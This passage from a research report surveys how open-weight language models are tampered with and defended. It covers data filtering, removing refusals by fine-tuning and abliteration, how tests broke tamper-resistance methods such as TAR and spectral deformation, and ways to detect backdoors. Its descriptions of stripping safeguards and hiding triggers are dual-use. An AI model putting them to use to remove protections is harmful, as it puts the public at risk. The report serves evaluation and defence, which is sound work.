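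The factor grew with model size for both methods, which is encouraging for developers of large models. However, it measures how much the filter held back learning during pretraining. Teaching the model medicine afterwards may take much less compute, because a filtered model, unlike one at the start of pretraining, has already learned grammar, chemistry and how to read a scientific article. In their own fine-tuning attacks, Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining, which is far less than the factor of 7,000.

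### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract. But none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract with each question.

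This matters because many people now run models as agents that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little when the task is to find a single fact, since a person who can find the abstract can also read it. The model would be more useful for a task that requires finding and combining material from a hundred papers. The 1,000 questions don't test that, because each needs only one abstract.

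Developers already use filtering despite this weakness. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it is the usual safeguard for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data. These models don't read prose, but a user could still supply a missing sequence.

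### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a compute budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for pretraining GLM-5. This is a much larger budget than that of any attacker discussed so far.

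The researchers first removed the model's refusals with a short reinforcement learning run that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it better at biology and, separately, at hacking, using the training system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

For biology, researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialised questions and exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but some of the gain came from removing refusals. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts. The modified model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed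 at that weakness. Refusals had rarely been the obstacle on that task.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models were about equal on average. The modified gpt-oss also scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, on SecureBio's tests when both could search the web. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity.

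The hacking results were weaker still. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the measurement uncertainty and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training could not reveal any hidden ability. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early.

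OpenAI also reused an earlier filter for hazardous biology when it pretrained gpt-oss, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as many articles about a subject can still learn most of its important facts. The researchers see a possible advantage in this result, since an attacker who adds more biology text might also gain little.

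A developer is well placed to run such a test, because few attackers have comparable software or experience. But OpenAI also wanted to publish the model, and its choices affected the result. It didn't try to restore the documents it had filtered out, which Wallace and colleagues say might have added more than reinforcement learning did. The training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools were basic. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what the same attacker could do with them. The result also dates from August 2025, and an attacker today could start from a much stronger open-weight model.

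### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering for hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more compute used for post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company found hacking ability had risen steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the selected text used between pretraining and post-training, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both but kept general coding tasks.

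Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and gave both versions an in-house test. Each task supplies the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, the finished program and a short hint. The model has three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for four models. All four match what a test of 21 tasks would produce:

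| Model | Score (per cent) | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 | 19 |

If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after Moonshot removed the security data, a difference that chance could easily produce. The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be chance, since the version that kept the data solved 12 more tasks than Kimi K3 and the released version still solved ten more. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the data Moonshot removed.

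One possible reason is that K3.1 Pro starts from Kimi K3, so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, before the cuts were made. *Deep Ignorance* removed text on its subject from the start of training, and a developer who did the same for hacking might see a larger effect. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data may also have missed some relevant text.

But earlier filtering would probably still be less effective for hacking than for biology. Attacking a program requires reading code, understanding how computers store data, and testing one idea after another. Programmers need all of these skills, and Moonshot deliberately kept them. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw has much of what it needs to exploit it, whereas a model can't use reasoning alone to work out the result of an obscure laboratory experiment it has never read about.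 Moonshot's test also supplies most of the necessary facts by including the source code in the prompt, and filtering failed for biology too when the facts were in the prompt.

Hacking tasks can also be checked automatically, by testing whether the attack works, so a model can learn from practice without written teaching material. Someone who wanted to restore what Moonshot removed could use public software flaws as exercises, though nobody has published how much compute this would take for this model. For most users it may not be worth the effort, because the released version already solves 81 per cent of the tasks and DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight, scores higher.

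### Skills that take a lot of reinforcement learning

The gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro came from training on a much larger scale than the 264 puzzles OpenAI used. Moonshot applied reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, which could strengthen the general abilities that gpt-oss lacked when it failed at hacking, such as managing a long task and using tools properly. Developers now get some of their largest gains after pretraining, as Z.ai also did with GLM-5.3.

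Such gains can take a great deal of compute because reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt, only about one bit in the experiments by Thinking Machines. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides a correction. An attempt at a long task might run to 20,000 tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so the whole attempt would take 160,000 operations per weight.

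A million attempts of this length would take about 0.18 per cent as much compute as pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, and a hundred million would take about 18 per cent. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the share of chip-hours would be higher. The real share for K3.1 Pro is unknown because, as Maier notes, Moonshot's announcement gives no compute figures.

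With the fraction at 18 per cent, a tamperer would need a developer's budget to repeat the training, so the tiny compute fractions for removing refusals don't carry over to skills of this kind. Reinforcement learning doesn't always take this much compute. Morris and colleagues needed only 90,000 attempts at school problems that their model could mostly solve already. More compute is needed when the model rarely succeeds at first, because an attacker can reward only successes that occur. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the compute goes into failures from which it learns almost nothing.

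A tamperer who downloads K3.1 Pro has no need to repeat this training, since the finished skills come with the weights.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can avoid much of the compute that reinforcement learning requires. The stronger model has already made the failed attempts, so the weaker model can train on finished solutions. These give it feedback at every token instead of a single reward at the end.

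According to the vendor blog Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude as training data. The blog says Moonshot trained its K2 model, which has 32 billion weights active at a time, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If there were five million conversations of 4,000 tokens each, they would total 20 billion tokens, equal to about 0.13% of K2's pretraining data. Training K2 on them once would take about 2,700 chip-hours at 400 trillion operations per second, or about $5,300 at $2 per chip-hour. Buying the conversations would probably cost more than training on them.

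That is thousands of times the price of removing refusals from Llama 3 70B, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model. However, the accusation doesn't establish how much skill such conversations transfer. In a small distillation test in OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking puzzles produced by an internal forerunner of o3, and it didn't improve. The test used few puzzles, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively, so a larger set of solutions or a less polished model might have given a different result.

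A copy also learns only from what the stronger model produces. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such help. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. In British and American government tests described by NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals don't explain its lower score.

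If that explanation is right, blocking those answers kept one skill out of the copy only temporarily. K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own hacking test, even though the security material was removed from its later training.

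## Attempts to make tampering more expensive

Deeper safety training and filtered pretraining data both make some kinds of tampering harder. Since 2024, researchers have also trained finished models specifically to resist modification, though they don't expect to make a model impossible to change. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make doing so laborious.

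### Tamper resistance as a cost

A model's resistance is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

resistance = min { cost of attack : harmfulness afterwards ≥ h and ability afterwards ≥ a }

The cost can be measured in examples, compute or training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The threshold h is how harmful the attacker wants the model to be, and a is how much ability the model must keep. A model that complies with every request but can't write a sensible answer is of little use to the attacker.

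A defender must also preserve the model's abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model with noise would make it highly resistant to tampering but useless. They exclude attackers who can use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

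Because resistance is a minimum, testing can only lower the estimate. If 26 attacks fail, a 27th might still succeed cheaply.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, includes the attacker in the training. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this meant training the model until its activations on hazardous text resembled random numbers. They then simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measured how well the safeguard survived each one, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. They made 750 such adjustments. The full objective is:

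minimise over θ: λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. L_safety is high when the attacked model is unsafe, and L_ability is high when the released model has become worse at harmless tasks. The two λs set the balance between them. The objective has two levels because attack(θ) is the result of training. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the weights after 64 steps of an attack takes a lot of compute, so the researchers calculated the correction for the attacked model and applied it to the original.

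The results depended heavily on the choice of L_safety. The version that worked better rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible tokens, and its resistance eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack. A more obvious version rewarded the model when the attacker's training went badly, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

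"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of TAR, a training method meant to keep a model's safeguards working after fine-tuning. The tests used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. The undefended model scored 70.5 per cent. The TAR model scored 28.1 per cent before any attack and an average of 35.2 per cent after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. A model with an earlier safeguard rose from 31.2 to 64.9 per cent after the attacks. TAR also lowered scores on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

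TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks on the TAR model succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences from 2024 change how the model represents harmful text internally. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, to remove the information an attacker would use. Circuit breakers instead push these activations until they are at right angles to the original ones. Later layers respond to particular directions in the activations, so the altered ones no longer produce the usual answer. Both methods also train the model to keep its normal behaviour on harmless text.

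The RepNoise paper reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, attacks on a RepNoise model succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. Attacks on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, more often than on the ordinary Llama 3, although circuit breakers had worked well against jailbreak prompts before the fine-tuning. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the RepNoise model was an older Llama 2.

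### The durability study

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the published tests of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. For RepNoise, they used the developers' weights, code, data and scoring, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. They ran each attack five times with different random orders. They found that random variation between runs was enough to make both defences fail.

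The results also varied when the researchers used different software to run the same attack, slightly altered the training configuration, or changed the standard text placed around each test question. An attacker needs little skill to make any of these changes. If a defence fails in one run out of five, an attacker needs five attempts on average.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites Qi and colleagues' durability study, claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

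Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to attacks they have tested thoroughly, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and does not cover other tools or longer attempts. The analogy is imperfect because a burglar has to start again on every safe, whereas one person can break a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone.

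### TamperBench

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test for defences that researchers had previously evaluated in different ways. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination, they ran 40 trials with different settings, about 7,600 in total. From each set, they kept the trial that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on an exam of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10 per cent, for example from 45 per cent to no lower than 40.5.

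The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. An automated grader checks whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model that complies but gives no useful information therefore scores low.

Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences. The undefended Llama 3 8B reached 0.88. The TAR version reached 0.12 less, but before any attack it scored only about 18 per cent on the exam, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

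The limit on lost ability prevents some misleading results. When the researchers removed the limit, their most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18 per cent on the exam, down from 59. The limit is only approximate, though, because an exam of 560 questions leaves each score uncertain by about two percentage points.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. None withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack with few steps and mostly harmless data. One defence, when tuned for that attack, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company whose customers fine-tune models without meaning harm. But against a full-strength attack, every model with a tuned defence still scored 0.82 or higher.

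Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone offered no protection.

### Safety scores and lost ability

A defended model can look safe because it has stopped working properly. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, guard against this by multiplying safety by ability. They measure both every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and add up the products:

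total resistance = ∫ safety(t) × ability(t) dt

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and ability is its average score on general exams. A model that stays safe for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of 11 models. An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, one with circuit breakers 0.297, and one with a defence called latent adversarial training 0.321. The 0.005 difference between latent adversarial training and no defence is hardly an improvement, since each test had only 100 questions.

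Over the whole attack, the TAR model got about 92 per cent of the hazardous questions wrong. Guessing among four answers would get only 75 per cent wrong, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and its average of about 14 per cent on the general exams supports this explanation.

### Methods that need no fine-tuning

Most of these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences, TAR and SEAM, against abliteration and against supplying the opening words of an answer, neither of which involves training. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that any adjustment towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

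Before the attacks, the defended models mostly gave harmful answers less than 10 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 16 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, the defence and the questions. For an 8-billion-weight Llama on one set of questions, the rate after abliteration was 73 per cent with SEAM, 26 per cent with TAR and 85 per cent with neither defence. A model defended with SEAM self-destructs when an attacker trains it, so an edit made without training doesn't trigger the defence.

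These rates somewhat overstate an attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But when they used separate questions to choose ten variants in advance, they still got an average of 85 per cent of the rate they got with the full set.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* proposes repairing the defences by adding abliteration to the defender's training, much as TAR adds fine-tuning. This lowers the attack's success rates by 10 to 20 per cent, which would still leave the attack on SEAM working more than half the time. The paper's conference abstract concludes that current defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment.

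### Claimed and tested resistance

Casper and colleagues describe a wide gap between developers' claims about their defences and the results of outside testing. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best result under outside testing is several hundred steps. Part of this gap may arise because some developers count examples while outside testers count steps. If each step uses 32 examples, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples, about as many as RepNoise's developers used. This difference in units doesn't explain the gap for TAR, because its original claim was resistance to 5,000 steps.

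Developers also tend to improve a defence against the attacks they have thought of, and then test it against similar ones. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Their finished model was still less reliable against adapters and against some step sizes not used in training. An attacker chooses a method after the developer has released the model, and needs only one that works.

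*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the step size matters. The researchers fine-tuned models using five step sizes, aiming for a score of 60 per cent on hazardous biology questions. With the smallest step size, the TAR model was still at 31 per cent when the test ended after about 500 steps. With the other four, it reached 60 per cent in 66 to 126 steps.

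| Model | Fewest steps to reach 60 per cent |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 10 |
| With circuit breakers | 23 |
| With RepNoise | 30 |
| With TAR | 66 |
| Separate model with filtered pretraining data | 126 |

These counts probably understate how long it takes to restore missing knowledge. The undefended model had all its knowledge and still started at 48 per cent, so some of the training must have taught the models to do well on this particular test.

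Even the strongest claimed resistance to tampering would add little to the cost of an attack. Training a model with 8 billion weights for 5,000 steps, with 32 examples of 500 tokens in each step, takes 80 million tokens and 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One chip running at 400 trillion operations per second would finish in under three hours, at a cost of about $5 if a chip-hour costs $2. The same attack on a model with 70 billion weights would take nearly a day and cost about $47. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether getting the training data would be a more serious obstacle.

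### Making further training unstable

Rosati and colleagues also developed a defence called spectral deformation, which rearranges the weights so that the model gives the same answers but is very hard to train further. Consider a model that computes its output as u × v × x, where x is the input, u = 1 and v = 3. If we change u to 0.001 and v to 3,000, the output is still 3x. Adding 0.001 to u now doubles the output, whereas the same change would have raised the original model's output by only 0.1%.

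Training must therefore adjust u in much smaller steps to avoid overshooting. The largest safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss's slope changes as a weight changes. For u, the curvature grows with the square of v, so the largest safe step size is now a million times smaller. Training can still adjust u at this step size, because each small change to u has a large effect. But in plain training all the weights share one step size, and at this size the others hardly move.

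In a real model, the method multiplies the largest singular values of certain layers, which are the factors by which those layers stretch their inputs most, and adds a layer after each one to cancel the effect. Rosati and colleagues did this to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model in under 15 seconds. Multiplying the singular values in an 8-billion-weight Llama by 10,000 hardly changed its scores on general tests, but every attempt to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology made it break down, at all five step sizes tested. Three training methods that adjust for curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

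The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights. It has no obvious effect on abliteration or misleading prompts, because the model still computes the same answers.

### A limit on slowing down training

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can undo this kind of defence with a moderate amount of extra compute. Suppose the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M. An attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, without changing what the model computes. If M is a billion, it falls to about 32,000 when k = 2, to 1,000 when k = 3 and to about 178 when k = 4.

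The researchers checked this on a model with one deformed layer. Training worked again with one extra layer for a multiplier of 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion. The extra layers reduced the multiplier per layer to 316, 100 and 178 respectively, while training still failed at 1,000 per layer. If the defender makes the multiplier 10,000 times larger, from 100,000 to a billion, the attacker therefore needs only two more layers.

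Undoing the defence takes more compute when it covers the whole model. The attacker had to make a model with 360 million weights about four times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000, six times larger for a million and ten times larger for 10 million. In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The defence had already more than doubled the model's size, so every user has to run a larger model.

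The proof assumes that the network is a chain of layers, that its inputs have a limited size, and that the parts between the weight matrices do not amplify their inputs much. The researchers extend it to common designs under further technical conditions. Given these assumptions, they also prove that a defender can raise the curvature without limit, while leaving the model's answers unchanged, only through the weight matrices, which are the same matrices the attack works on.

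The researchers conclude that no defence that relies on slowing down training can stop a capable attacker. This goes somewhat further than the theorems, because training might also be slow if it gets stuck in a poor solution or if good weights are far away. The researchers set these possibilities aside because of earlier theory and experiments.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, question whether high curvature is enough to slow training in the first place. The usual argument uses the ratio κ between the largest and smallest curvature. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, the distance to the best weights after t steps satisfies:

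distance² after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × initial distance²

If κ is a million, the right-hand side takes about 693,000 steps to halve. But it is only an upper limit on the distance, so actual training may be much faster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also flatten the loss around the released weights, so that each step towards harmful behaviour has little effect. In one test with mostly harmless fine-tuning data, raising the curvature ratio alone cut harmful answers from 23.9 to 20.1 per cent, flattening alone cut them to 10.4 per cent, and doing both cut them to 3.7 per cent.

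Nguyen and colleagues' model lost its advantage with more training when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmful. After five passes through the data, it gave harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for RepNoise and 43 per cent for TAR. After 100 passes, all three were between 52 and 56 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

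The limit does not apply to defences that work differently, such as leaving the knowledge out of the model. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at encryption and at hardware that checks what it is running. They still think slowing down training is useful when nobody is trying to get around the defence, for example to keep a company from accidentally removing a model's safeguards while adapting it to its own work.

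## Detecting tampering and undoing it

No known defence stops a determined tamperer from changing a model, so people who use other people's models need ways to notice a change and reverse it. Missing refusals are easy to notice, because anyone can send the model harmful requests. Backdoors are much harder to find. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned agents that produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger and scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

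### Hashes and signatures

Tampering is easy to detect when someone has altered a model file after its developer published it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that is often 256 bits long. Changing even one of a model's 70 billion weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A user can compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the developer published. Hashing the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B at a gigabyte per second takes less than two and a half minutes.

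An attacker who can replace the model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. To guard against this, the developer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced software for signing AI models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and in June it published a standard format (OpenSSF, 2025). Google (2023) points out that when models are signed, a tampered one either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it.

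A valid signature on a model confirms only that the file is the one its creators signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes further, describing it as confirmation that the model is exactly what they intended. But a developer who unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model, and the signature would still be valid.

Records of how a developer built a model can help trace tampering. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records running from the training data to the model's individual answers. If someone later found a poisoned document, these records could show which models had trained on it, but they would not reveal that the document was poisoned. Sharif also notes that no production system signs its answers to tie them to a particular model version, so customers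 of a closed model cannot check which weights they are using.

A hash also can't show whether a change is harmful. Compressing a model or fine-tuning it for customer service changes the hash just as completely as planting a backdoor does.

### Comparing a model with its original

Anyone who has both versions of a model can subtract the original weights from the modified ones. The result is as large as the model, so it needs summarising. *Watch the Weights* (2025) breaks each matrix of differences into separate directions and keeps those that account for most of the change. In the simplest case there is only one direction, and the change adds one pattern to the layer's output in response to one pattern in its input. If the added pattern is unusually strong while the model reads a prompt, the prompt is probably activating something the fine-tuning taught.

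According to Khilar, this method flagged between 56 and 100 per cent of prompts containing a backdoor trigger, with false alarms on at most 1 per cent of prompts. It should also make abliteration easy to recognise, because abliteration removes the same direction from many matrices.

The monitor in *Watch the Weights* needs a triggered prompt to arrive before it can raise an alarm. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looked for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model at all. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because they mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with the scores from several harmless versions:

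z = (score in the suspect − average score in harmless versions) / standard deviation in harmless versions

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. A related check, which tests whether a model has a backdoor, flagged none of six clean models.

Those models had fewer than 400 million weights, and comparing weights seems to work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, reached a similar conclusion after a programme of several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues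 (2026) write that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large models.

Activations can be more informative than weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the passages.

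The average differences in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted these averages into the nearest tokens, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant to that subject. They also added a multiple of the average difference to the model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. When the researchers used this method and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response began with a cosy cat coffee.

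Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and their training data included false facts and harmful advice. With the clues and five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent without the clues, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the agent earned one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models with the clues and 1 per cent without.

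The researchers attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always giving baking-related words a slightly higher probability, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that contained the trace with the same part from the original model. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

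Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, though it could also weaken what the model learned. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into an assistant, left few traces or none. The method is therefore best at exposing narrow, crude changes. None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, and a behaviour that stays inactive on ordinary text may be harder to detect from such text.

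### Searching for a trigger without a clean copy

A trustworthy original doesn't always exist. If the poison entered during pretraining, every published version contains it. An auditor then has to find the trigger from the suspect model alone, and trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) show how much work it takes to search for even a short trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. In one test they tried about 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million runs per model. At 100 tokens a run, a chip performing 400 trillion operations per second would take about four hours to test a model with 8 billion weights. Testing all 2.5 billion possible pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in the same way would take the chip almost 50 years. Each token an attacker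 adds to the trigger requires almost no extra compute but makes an exhaustive search 50,000 times longer.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor that Hughes and colleagues examined this way. However, they had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the test measured only whether an auditor could recognise it once it was listed. They also assumed that the auditor knew which behaviour to look for. Three methods that built up a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but many models without a backdoor also have such strings. On one backdoored model, 97 per cent of random candidates had the desired effect, so the trigger's first place there was uninformative.

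*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to shorten the list of candidate triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more exactly than their other fine-tuning data, so the paper's scanner has the model generate text without a question, under 510 different settings, and looks for recurring strings. It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.

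The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of the six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-phrase backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct what the backdoor makes the model write, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

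| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner (per cent found) | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 | 77 | 42 |

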